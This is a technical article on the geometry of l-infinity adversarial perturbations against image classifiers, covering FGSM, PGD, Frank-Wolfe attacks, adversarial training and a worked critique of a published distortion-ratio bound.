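# The geometry of l-infinity adversarial perturbations and the smoothness that adversarial training induces

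## Norms, attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the usual setting, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts a person would hardly notice, and a neural network that recognised the original now gives it a different label. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from such altered images, paired with their correct labels. It has held up where many other defences failed. It also changes the shape of the network's loss, a measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce. An attack changes the input to increase this loss, so the path it takes and the distance it covers give some information about the loss's shape.

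### Measuring a perturbation

Write δ for the perturbation, the list of d numbers that the attacker adds to the d coordinates of the input. Three norms measure its size:

- the l1 norm adds up the absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|
- the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)
- the l-infinity norm is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

For the perturbation (3, −4) they come to 7, 5 and 4.

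Much robustness research caps the l-infinity norm of the perturbation at a small number epsilon (ε). The allowed inputs then fill a cube centred on the clean input, called the l-infinity ball. At the cube's corners, every coordinate of the perturbation equals plus or minus ε.

The cap leaves the l2 length wide open. A perturbation that moves one coordinate by ε and leaves the rest alone has length ε. A corner has length √(d·ε²) = ε√d, and nothing in the ball is longer, because no term in the sum of squares can exceed ε². Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, divide the l2 length by this maximum and call the result the distortion ratio:

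‖δ‖₂ / (ε√d)

It runs from 0 at the clean input to 1 at a corner.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. Pixel values are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the usual ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the original 255-step brightness scale. The maximum Euclidean length of a perturbation is then 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Changing only one coordinate by the full ε gives a length of 0.031, and the ratio of this length to the maximum is 0.018.

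A perturbation drawn uniformly at random from the l-infinity ball of radius ε is a useful reference point. Each of its d coordinates has a mean square of ε²/3, so its squared l2 length is near dε²/3, and the ratio of its length to the maximum, ε√d, is near 1/√3, or 0.58. With 3,072 coordinates, the ratio seldom differs from 0.58 by more than 0.01. An attack with the same ratio need not be random, however.

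### One step, then many

Suppose for a moment that the loss L is linear around the input x. Let g be the input gradient, the list of slopes of the loss along each input coordinate. Then

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d

and the attacker can treat each coordinate separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the cap allows, which makes it ε|gᵢ|. So the best perturbation is δ = ε·sign(g), a corner of the ball, and the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁. (A coordinate with a slope of exactly zero can take any value without changing the result.)

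*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this argument to explain why tiny changes do so much damage. The cap on each coordinate stays fixed as d grows, but the total gain grows in proportion to d. On CIFAR-10, an average slope of 0.01 per coordinate gives a total gain of about 0.96, with an average of 0.0003 from each coordinate.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the linear solution to nonlinear networks. The attacker computes the network's loss against the true label, backpropagates to find the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and adds ε times the sign of each gradient component to the image. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

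A perturbation's direction matters far more than its length. A random corner of the l-infinity ball has a distortion ratio of exactly 1, the same as FGSM, but its positive and negative contributions to the loss tend to cancel. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random corner noise, its error on FGSM examples was still 86.2%. Training on FGSM examples reduced that error to 17.9%.

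FGSM trusts one gradient, measured at the clean image, for the whole trip to the corner. If the gradient changes on the way, the corner may be a poor choice. Projected gradient descent (PGD) checks the gradient again as it goes. The name comes from minimisation; as an attack the method climbs. With a step size α, it works as follows:

1. Start at δ = 0, or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + δ and add α times its sign to δ.
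3. Project back into the ball. For a cube this means clipping: any coordinate above ε becomes ε, and any coordinate below −ε becomes −ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times. PGD-10 means ten repeats.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained on CIFAR-10 using PGD with seven steps of size 2 and an ε of 8, on the 0–255 pixel scale. If a coordinate of the perturbation starts at zero and its gradient keeps the same sign, it reaches the face of the cube of allowed perturbations in four steps and stays there. If the sign keeps flipping, the coordinate can finish well inside the cube. Where PGD ends up therefore depends partly on how consistent the gradient's signs are from step to step.

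Tsiligkaridis and Roberts point out that a large step size makes PGD's distortion ratio maximal for trivial reasons. With a step size of α = 2ε, each step carries every coordinate to a face of the cube or beyond it, and clipping leaves it on that face whatever the earlier gradients were. FGSM's ratio is also trivially maximal, since the method goes to a corner by construction. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts therefore used the Frank-Wolfe attack, whose result is a weighted average of the corners given by the signed gradients along its path.

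### Adversarial training and its tests

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on clean images small. Mądry and colleagues put the worst allowed perturbation inside that objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack on an image x with label y, and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice the two alternate. PGD searches for a perturbation of each image in a batch that raises the loss while the weights are fixed, and then the weights take an ordinary training step on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies that step when the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for the networks considered here, so the justification for the procedure is the observation that it lowers the adversarial loss.

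Finding the exact inner maximum is computationally intractable in general. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate local maxima, far apart in the ball, with very similar loss values. This is somewhat reassuring, though a much higher maximum could still exist that gradient methods did not find.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) estimate in *Fast is better than free* that training against N-step PGD takes about N times as long as ordinary training, so single-step training with FGSM remains attractive.

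Researchers judge adversarial training by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack and ε. The attack has to be stated because the score depends on it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Robust accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because another attack may succeed on images where that one failed.

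Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two weaknesses in plain PGD that inflate measured robust accuracy. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves the attack stuck. It also usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the network is very confident and can then be rounded to exactly zero. They proposed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which maximizes a loss that does not depend on the network's confidence. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers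 reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test, and it has become the common test.

In an early snapshot of the public leaderboard RobustBench, a standard network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy has since improved. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) tallied 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images.

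Much of the need for such testing comes from gradient masking, which makes a model appear robust because gradient-based attacks fail to find adversarial examples that still exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as a case where the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one major conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly. They also listed symptoms of masking, such as FGSM beating an iterative attack, or random sampling finding adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. PGD-based adversarial training passed their checks.

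Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a network can satisfy the single-step training objective either by becoming robust everywhere in the ball or by making its loss bend so sharply near the data that the single step lands on a harmless perturbation. Wong and colleagues gave the name catastrophic overfitting to the sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a run in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around the 23rd pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The problem is still open, and *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes both a new early warning for it and a new way to prevent it.

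### Three meanings of "smooth"

People often say that adversarial training makes the loss smoother. "Smoother" can refer to any of three properties, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

When the input gradient g is small, perturbing the image changes the loss only slightly at first, and the linear estimate of the attacker's gain, ε‖g‖₁, is low.

Smoothness can also mean that the input gradient changes little from point to point. Input curvature measures this through the eigenvalues of the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Gradient alignment measures it through the cosine between the gradients at two nearby points. A linear loss has a constant gradient, however steep it is, so FGSM is the best possible attack on it.

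The gradient at the clean input can be a poor guide to how much a capped perturbation can raise the loss. Let t be the change to a single coordinate, capped at 8/255. The loss 5t has a slope of 5 everywhere and rises by 0.16 at the cap. The loss 500t² has a slope of zero at the clean input but rises by 0.49 at the cap, about three times as much. An attacker who looked only at the gradient at t = 0 would miss this larger rise.

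Tramèr and colleagues compared a standard image classifier with one whose gradient had been masked by single-step adversarial training. The masked network had the larger average input gradient, 0.17 against 0.10, so flatness did not protect it from single-step attacks. Instead, its gradient was unsteady. The cosine between its single-step and multi-step perturbations averaged 0.02, against 0.13 for the standard network.

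The remaining property is the smoothness of the loss in the weights, with the image held fixed. It governs how easily training proceeds, and adversarial training can reduce it. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with a single weight θ, a clean input of 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). With ε = 0.6, the worst input is 1.6 when θ is positive and 0.4 when θ is negative. As θ rises through zero, the worst input switches from one end of the interval to the other and the slope of the adversarial loss in θ jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, while the clean loss has no such kink. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (Yamada, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) proves that adversarial training with an l2 cap on the perturbation sharpens the loss in the weights for logistic regression. *Smoothness Analysis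 of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that how rough this loss becomes depends on the constraint placed on the attacker.

Researchers dispute whether adversarial training produces a steady input gradient, and whether that steadiness is why it regularises. Regularising a model keeps it from fitting its training data too closely, so that it does better on data it has not seen. Goodfellow and colleagues called adversarial training an effective regulariser because it cut one network's error on clean MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improves accuracy under attack but usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

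In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) note that the regularity of the loss might be the main effect of adversarial training and the source of robustness, or it might be a by-product of something more complicated. Measuring the loss around robust networks can show whether the gradient is steadier there, but not whether that steadiness causes the robustness. Testing this requires making the gradient steady by other means and checking whether robustness follows.

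## How far Frank-Wolfe attacks move in the l2 norm

The l2 length of an attack can indicate how steady the input gradient is, and measuring it takes little compute. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts worked out this connection in a paper published at CVPR 2022. It relies on the Frank-Wolfe attack, whose perturbation is a weighted average of corners of the l-infinity ball, because the l2 length of that average has an exact formula.

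### The attack as an average of corners

Frank and Wolfe published their algorithm for constrained optimisation in 1956. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, adapted it to attack neural networks because they wanted shorter perturbations. They argued that PGD's projections tend to put the result on or near the boundary of the ball. A Frank-Wolfe attack never leaves the ball, so it needs no projection.

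Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2021), in *Understanding Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of their paper, give the attack in a plain form. Each step, numbered from k = 0, goes as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient at x + δ_k and take its sign in every coordinate. Call the result s_k.
2. Pick the corner ε·s_k. If the loss were linear with this gradient, no other point in the ball would have a higher loss.
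3. Move part of the way to that corner: δ_{k+1} = (1 − γ_k)·δ_k + γ_k·ε·s_k

The fraction γ_k equals c/(c + k), where c is a constant of at least 1, so it shrinks as the attack goes on. With c = 2 it is 2/(k + 2), which Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) call a standard choice in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*.

At k = 0 the fraction is 1 for any c, so the first step goes all the way to the FGSM corner, and a one-step Frank-Wolfe attack is the same as FGSM. The next gradient is computed at that corner, which in the usual CIFAR-10 setting is an l2 distance of 1.74 from the clean image. Each later step moves only part of the way towards the newest corner.

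Writing out two steps shows the pattern. After one step, δ_1 = ε·s_0. With c = 2, the next fraction is 2/3, so

δ_2 = ε·(⅓·s_0 + ⅔·s_1)

Every further step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − γ_k and gives the new corner the weight γ_k. After K steps,

δ_K = ε·(α_0·s_0 + α_1·s_1 + … + α_{K−1}·s_{K−1})

where α_l = γ_l·(1 − γ_{l+1})·…·(1 − γ_{K−1}). The weights are all positive, and they always sum to 1: if the old ones did, the new sum is (1 − γ_k) + γ_k. They also never decrease along the path. For c = 1 they are all equal to 1/K. For c = 2 they work out as 2(l + 1)/(K(K + 1)), so they grow in proportion to 1, 2, 3 and so on. In a 20-step attack with c = 2, the gradient at the clean image has a weight of 1/210 and the last gradient has a weight of 20/210.

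Each coordinate of the perturbation then equals ε times the difference between the total weight of the steps on which its slope was positive and the total weight of those on which it was negative. The coordinate ends at ε or −ε if the slope never changes sign, and strictly between −ε and ε if it changes sign even once.

Korotkova and Katrutsa mostly ran the attack with a cap on the l1 norm. The attack then averages corners of the l1 ball, each of which changes a single coordinate, so K steps can alter at most K coordinates. Against a 56-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, ten steps altered an average of only 2.78 of the 3,072 coordinates, because the attack kept returning to the same few.

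Chen and colleagues used a slightly different version that takes the sign of a running average of past gradients. This averaging, called momentum, steadies the choice of corner. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts leave momentum out, which matters because it would hide some of the sign changes they want to measure.

### From sign changes to length

The squared length of the weighted average is a double sum over the steps:

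‖δ_K‖₂² = ε² · Σ_l Σ_j α_l·α_j·(s_l · s_j)

Every entry of a signed gradient is +1 or −1, leaving aside slopes of exactly zero, so each signed gradient has length √d. The dot product s_l · s_j is therefore d·cos β_lj, where β_lj is the angle between the two signed gradients. For l = j it is just d. Dividing by ε²d gives the square of the distortion ratio:

ratio² = Σ_l α_l² + 2·Σ_{l<j} α_l·α_j·cos β_lj

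Because the weights sum to 1, squaring their sum gives Σ_l α_l² + 2·Σ_{l<j} α_l·α_j = 1. Substituting for Σ_l α_l² leaves the formula that Tsiligkaridis and Roberts prove:

‖δ_K‖₂ / (ε√d) = √(1 − 2·Σ_{l<j} α_l·α_j·(1 − cos β_lj))

This is an identity. It assumes nothing about the network or the shape of its loss. A counting version is often easier to use. If a share f_lj of the coordinates have different signs at steps l and j, the dot product is d·(1 − 2f_lj), so 1 − cos β_lj = 2f_lj and

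ratio = √(1 − 4·Σ_{l<j} α_l·α_j·f_lj)

Consider an example with ten coordinates and two steps weighted 1/3 and 2/3, where the gradient changes sign in one coordinate between the clean image and the FGSM corner. The perturbation ends at full size ε in the other nine coordinates. In the flipped one it ends at ε/3, on the side opposite to where it started. The squared l2 norm is therefore (9 + 1/9)·ε², which is 0.911 of the maximum, 10ε². Taking the square root, the l2 norm is 0.955 of its maximum. With three flips, this ratio falls to 0.856.

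| Share of signs that flip | Cosine between signed gradients | Distortion ratio, two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.955 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.856 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.745 |
| 100% | −1 | 0.333 |

Two steps can't push the ratio below a third, because the newest corner always has twice the weight of the old one. Longer attacks can go lower. If the signs at each of 20 steps were independent coin tosses, the ratio would be about 0.26 with c = 2, well below the 0.58 of a point drawn at random from the ball. A 20-step ratio of 0.5 means that about 40% of the signs disagree, on a weighted average over all pairs of steps, compared with about 5% for a ratio of 0.95.

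### Standard and robust networks

Averaging tends to pull a perturbation into the interior of the ball, so Frank-Wolfe attacks might be expected to have a small l2 norm on any network. Chen and colleagues observed low distortion on standard networks but did not look at robust ones. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained each of three network architectures both in the standard way and adversarially with PGD-10, then attacked them on the CIFAR-10 test set with FW(20) at ε = 8/255.

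The attacks had small distortion ratios on the standard networks and ratios close to 1 on the robust networks, in all three architectures. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts present the ratios as density curves rather than averages, so the separation is clear but not summarized in a single number. According to their formula, the ratios differ because the gradient's signs change a good deal along the attack path on standard networks and very little on robust ones.

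The l2 difference between the two kinds of network barely shows in the l-infinity norm, where nearly all attacks on both came close to the maximum ε. This is expected from the averaging, because one coordinate whose sign stays the same for all 20 steps is enough to bring the norm to ε, and an image with 3,072 coordinates will usually have one.

A ratio near 1 for FW(20) is mostly evidence that the later gradients agree with one another. It doesn't establish that the gradient at the clean image already points to the right corner, because that gradient has less than 0.5% of the weight when c = 2 and only 5% when c = 1. FW(2) tests this more directly, since it compares only the gradient signs at the clean image with those at the FGSM corner.

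A high ratio also does not make a network robust. In two-class logistic regression, the input gradient for a given label is always the same weight vector times a scalar of fixed sign, so no sign ever flips and every Frank-Wolfe attack has a ratio of exactly 1. Such a model can still be very easy to fool. Korotkova and Katrutsa attacked a ten-class logistic regression model on MNIST, whose gradient can turn somewhat as the class probabilities change, and FGSM at ε = 0.1 reduced its accuracy from 92.68% to 0.44%. The experiment with three architectures therefore shows that adversarial training produces robustness and steady gradient signs together, but not whether either causes the other.

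Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also tracked the ratio during the first three epochs of Frank-Wolfe adversarial training on a ResNet18, using several step sizes. The ratio varied a lot at first but settled within one epoch, which they take as a sign that the gradients along the path align quickly. Three epochs are too few to tell whether the ratio remains stable.

#### Why the same measurement is harder with PGD

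Tsiligkaridis and Roberts argue that distortion and robustness are not linked for PGD, because large steps trivially maximize its ratio. In the ten-coordinate example, steps of 2ε give a ratio of 1 no matter how many signs flip.

With smaller steps, sign changes can again reduce the l2 norm of a PGD perturbation. If PGD takes two steps of ε/2 from the clean image, the nine steady coordinates reach ε and the flipped one returns to zero, for a ratio of 0.949. But clipping can still remove the effect of earlier steps. Suppose PGD takes ten steps of ε/4, and a coordinate's slope is negative for the first two steps and positive for the other eight. The coordinate goes down to −ε/2, climbs to ε in six steps and stays there. Its final position is the same as if the sign had never changed. In a Frank-Wolfe attack, the two early steps would keep a positive weight, so the coordinate would end short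 of ε.

So "does not exist" is too strong, because PGD's length does respond to sign changes when its steps are small. But the measured length also depends on the step size, and some sign changes don't affect it. The Frank-Wolfe ratio similarly depends on c. As c grows, each step goes nearly all the way to the newest corner, and the ratio approaches 1 regardless of the gradients. With c = 100 and two steps, flipping every sign still gives a ratio of 0.98. The measurement is informative because people use a small c.

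### Whether extra steps add anything

On their code page, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts conclude from the formula that attacks are inefficient if they take many steps and end with high distortion. If they are right, training on such attacks wastes computation.

At a ratio of exactly 1, no gradient sign has changed, so every step has picked the same corner and the long attack ends where FGSM did. PGD started from that corner would not improve on it either, because each step would push outwards and clipping would bring it back. Chen and colleagues use a more general measure, the Frank-Wolfe gap, to judge whether an attack has converged. It is the largest further gain available anywhere in the ball under a linear approximation at the current point. At the FGSM corner it equals 2ε times the sum of |gᵢ| over the coordinates whose signs have flipped, so with no flips it is zero. A better corner may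 still exist, but following the gradient from this one won't lead to it.

Real ratios are a little below 1, and for these Tsiligkaridis and Roberts offer a bound. Suppose the ratio is at least √(1 − η), so that η is the share of the squared length that sign changes may have removed. They claim that the K-step perturbation lies close to the FGSM corner:

‖δ_K − ε·s_0‖₂ / (ε√d) ≤ √(K − 1) · √η

The two-step example contradicts this. With one flip in ten coordinates, η is 1 − 0.911 = 0.089, so the bound is √0.089, or 0.30. The only coordinate that differs from FGSM moves from ε to −ε/3, or from −ε to ε/3, a distance of 4ε/3. Dividing by ε√10 gives an actual distance of 0.42, which exceeds the bound.

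The proof goes wrong in one line, and the repair is short. For two signed gradients, ‖s_l − s_j‖₂² = 2d·(1 − cos β_lj), so the length formula turns the condition on the ratio into

Σ_{l<j} α_l·α_j·‖s_l − s_j‖₂² ≤ η·d

Since the weights sum to 1, the difference from the FGSM corner is

δ_K − ε·s_0 = ε·Σ_{l≥1} α_l·(s_l − s_0)

The triangle inequality and then the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, applied to the K − 1 terms of this sum, give

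‖δ_K − ε·s_0‖₂² ≤ ε²·(K − 1)·Σ_{l≥1} α_l²·‖s_l − s_0‖₂²

At this point the published proof replaces α_l² with α_0·α_l, whose sum the condition on the ratio controls. That would be valid if the later weights were no larger than α_0. They are at least as large, and for any c above 1 they are strictly larger, so the replacement makes the right-hand side too small. A correct version keeps track of the difference: α_l² = α_0·α_l·(α_l/α_0), and α_l/α_0 can't exceed α_{K−1}/α_0. The bound becomes

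‖δ_K − ε·s_0‖₂ / (ε√d) ≤ √((K − 1)·α_{K−1}/α_0) · √η

In the two-step example, the last weight is twice the first, the new constant is √2, and the bound is 0.42, which equals the actual distance. When c = 1, all weights are equal and the published constant is correct.

The qualitative claim still holds after this correction. For a fixed number of steps, the distance to the FGSM corner must still shrink to zero in proportion to √η as the ratio approaches 1. With c = 2, the constant is √(K(K − 1)), which is 1.4 for two steps, 4.5 for five and 19.5 for twenty. Since no two points in the ball are more than 2 apart on this scale, the corrected bound for FW(20) adds no restriction until the ratio exceeds about 0.995. With the published constant, that threshold would have been 0.89.

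The crude proof explains only part of this weakness, because a very long perturbation can in fact be very different from FGSM's. Suppose that 30% of the signs flip right after the first step of FW(20) and then hold for the remaining 19. With c = 2, the clean gradient has so little weight that it barely shortens the perturbation, and the flipped coordinates end at 99% of ε on the other side. The ratio is 0.997, but the perturbation is 1.09 away from the FGSM corner, more than half the greatest possible distance. The published bound would allow at most 0.33, while the corrected one allows up to 1.47.

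Even here, most of the steps change little. The first five steps of the same path end within 0.07 of the 20-step result, because the signs settled early. The case for stopping an attack sooner is therefore stronger than the case for replacing it with FGSM. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts have a separate constant for comparing the full attack with a shorter one of two or more steps, and its proof doesn't contain the mistake. But the constant is large, about 26 for comparing five steps with twenty at c = 2, so it again gives no guarantee until the ratio reaches roughly 0.997. The ratios on robust networks suggest that short attacks would do nearly as well, but the bounds don't prove it at ratios ordinarily considered high.

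A small distance between two perturbations matters for training only if the network responds to them similarly. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts therefore assume that the loss gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance between two inputs. The weight updates computed from a long and a short attack then differ by at most L·C·√η·ε√d on average over a batch, where C is the constant from the relevant distance bound. They use this result to support an algorithm that uses fewer attack steps when distortion is high. The assumption is itself a form of smoothness, so the argument is not evidence that the loss is smooth. If L is large enough, two nearby perturbations could still produce quite different updates.

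### Steady signs without a smooth loss

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts summarise their formula by saying that higher distortion is equivalent to lower gradient variation along the attack path. This is exactly true for the signs of the gradient, but it can fail in both directions for the gradient itself.

A loss can curve steeply without any coordinate of its gradient changing sign. For example, if each coordinate contributes t + 500t² to the loss, where t is the change in that coordinate, the slope rises from 1 at the clean input to about 32 at the cap of 8/255. Every slope stays positive along the path, so the Frank-Wolfe attack remains at the FGSM corner with a ratio of 1. The loss rises by 0.52 per coordinate, while a linear estimate from the clean input would predict 0.03.

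Slopes near zero cause the opposite problem. Suppose five coordinates have a slope of 1 throughout, while the slopes of another five change from 0.001 at the clean input to −0.001 at the FGSM corner. The cosine between the two gradients, the usual measure of their alignment, is 0.999998 even though half the signs have flipped. The two-step ratio is 0.745, as low as if the signs were unrelated.

This second case also weakens a claim on the code page, where Tsiligkaridis and Roberts write that low distortion signals strong many-step attacks that are likely to succeed. Here the Frank-Wolfe gap at the FGSM corner is only 0.01ε, while a linear loss with the clean gradient would have risen by about 5ε between the clean input and that corner, so more steps would be expected to add only about 0.2% to the rise. Low distortion makes a stronger attack possible, but whether one exists depends on how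 steep the loss is in the coordinates that flipped.

Gradient size appears more explicitly in the analysis when the perturbation is bounded in the l2 norm. The attack averages gradients scaled to unit length instead of signed gradients, and the length formula uses the cosines between the gradients themselves. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts show that for such attacks the gradient's direction changes between two points by at most L times the distance between them, divided by the smaller of the two gradient lengths. A smoother loss, with a lower L, therefore raises the guaranteed minimum length of the perturbation if the gradients stay the same size, but may not if they also shrink.

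The same logic applies to a single coordinate under an l-infinity cap. The slope along that coordinate can change sign only if it changes by more than its own size. So steady signs are evidence that the gradient changes little relative to the size of its slopes, which could be due to lower curvature or steeper slopes. The gap between standard and robust networks is consistent with adversarial training lowering curvature, but settling the question requires measuring the input Hessian directly.

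An attack also samples the gradient at only K points. For FW(2) these are the clean image and one corner of the ball, so the loss could rise and fall sharply between them without affecting the ratio. FW(20) samples more points, but they all lie on a single path determined by the gradients, so even a high FW(20) ratio is not evidence about the loss in other directions.

Finally, the formula leaves out the limits on pixel values, which must stay between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues note that image attacks need an extra clipping operation after each step to keep them there. A pure black value doesn't move if the gradient pushes it down. Suppose 10% of an image's values are at one extreme or the other and the gradient pushes half of these outwards. Then 5% of the coordinates stay put, and the ratio can't exceed 0.975 even if no sign flips. Someone who applied the two-step formula to that ratio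 would wrongly infer that 5.6% of the signs had flipped. If every value is pure black or pure white and half the pushes point outwards, the ratio can't exceed 0.71. MNIST digits, with their black backgrounds, come fairly close to this. Comparing a standard and a robust network on the same images removes some of the problem because the same pixels are at their limits for both, but the two gradients may push those pixels in different directions.

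## Why shorter perturbations help single-step training

Frank-Wolfe attacks on robust networks produce perturbations with large l2 length, yet training a network on long single-step perturbations often destroys its robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced much of this failure to the l2 length of the training perturbations while trying to explain why a fix that takes little compute worked.

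### FGSM with a random start

Wong and colleagues fixed single-step training by changing where the step begins. Their attack draws a starting perturbation u uniformly from the l-infinity ball, then takes one PGD step of size α from u.

They trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested with 50-step PGD using ten random restarts. Robust accuracies below are against this attack unless another is named. Plain FGSM training gave 0.00% robust accuracy. Adding a random start gave 44.01% with α = ε and 46.06% with α = 10/255, or 1.25ε. With α = 16/255, robust accuracy was again 0.00%.

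A step of 2ε always ends at a corner of the ball, as plain FGSM does. Wong and colleagues therefore suggested that networks overfit to the corners and that a random start helps by spreading the training examples through the ball.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether adversarial training needs perturbations from the interior of the l-infinity ball. They trained with PGD-10 but moved each finished perturbation to a corner of the ball, so the network never saw an interior point. Averaged over five runs each, robust accuracy was 50.64% with this change and 50.48% with ordinary PGD-10 training. Interior points are evidently unnecessary when an attack uses ten gradients to choose the corner, but they might still help an attack that uses only one.

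The random start also helps only over a limited range of ε. With α = 1.25ε, it raised the largest ε at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy fell back to 0%.

### The expected length

The explanation that Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer instead is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. A single coordinate shows why. Suppose its start u is uniform between −ε and ε and its slope is positive. It ends at u + α, or at ε if u + α is larger than that. Clipping affects a share α/(2ε) of the starts. The average squared end point is then

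(1/2ε) · [α·ε² + ∫ t² dt from α − ε to ε] = ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

where the first term in the bracket comes from the clipped starts and the integral from the others. A negative slope gives the same answer by symmetry. Summing over d coordinates and taking the square root gives the lemma:

root-mean-square length = √d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

The mean length can't exceed this value, and in high dimensions the two are nearly equal. For α = 1.25ε, the formula gives 0.89 times the maximum length, ε√d.

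The proof treats u as uniform even after fixing the sign of the slope. This is correct only if the sign doesn't depend on where the coordinate starts. Suppose each coordinate contributed 500t² to the loss, where t is its change from the clean image. Its slope would always point away from the clean image, a step of 1.25ε would move every coordinate to a face of the l-infinity ball, and the ratio would be 1 instead of 0.89. The assumption is reasonable for a network whose gradient signs are steady, as they usually are early in training.

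### Why length matters to a single step

The second-order Taylor expansion of the loss is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

where g is the input gradient and H the input Hessian. FGSM maximises the linear part and ignores the last term. If no eigenvalue of H is larger than h in absolute value, the last term is at most ½·h·‖δ‖₂². The bound on the linearisation error therefore grows with the squared l2 length, and shortening the perturbation from 1 to 0.89 of the maximum lowers it by 21%. The actual error also depends on direction, since a short perturbation along a sharply curved direction can have a larger error than a long one along a flat direction.

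A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so ReLU networks have kinks where the second derivatives in Taylor's formula don't exist. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured the linear approximation's error directly. They took corner perturbations and set varying shares of the coordinates to zero, which shortens the l2 length while the l-infinity norm stays at ε. Over 512 test images, the error depended strongly on l2 length for both a standard and a PGD-trained network. It was also much higher for FGSM perturbations than for random ones, so length alone doesn't determine the error.

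The lemma measures length from the clean image, but with a random start the attack computes its gradient at x + u, so the relevant linear approximation is around x + u. Under the lemma's assumption, the root-mean-square distance from x + u to the final point is √d·√(α² − α³/(3ε)).

| Step size α | Length from the clean image, as a share of ε√d | Length from the random start, as a share of ε√d |
|---|---|---|
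| ε | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1.25ε | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 2ε | 1.00 | 1.15 |

At the recommended step of 1.25ε, the move is only about 5% shorter than FGSM's, and the error bound around the starting point falls by 9% rather than 21%. The explanation still gets the direction of the effect right, and it fits the failure at 2ε, where the move is longer than FGSM's. But the reduction in length may be too small to account for the whole effect.

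Shortening plain FGSM's step is a more direct test. At ε = 8/255, a ratio of 0.89 corresponds to a step of about 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with that step and no randomness, stopping each run before any collapse. Robust accuracy averaged 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for random-start FGSM and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. Every training perturbation was a corner of a slightly smaller cube, so this is better evidence than the PGD experiment that training doesn't need varied perturbations. It is weaker evidence about l2 length in particular, because a shorter step also reduces the largest change to any coordinate.

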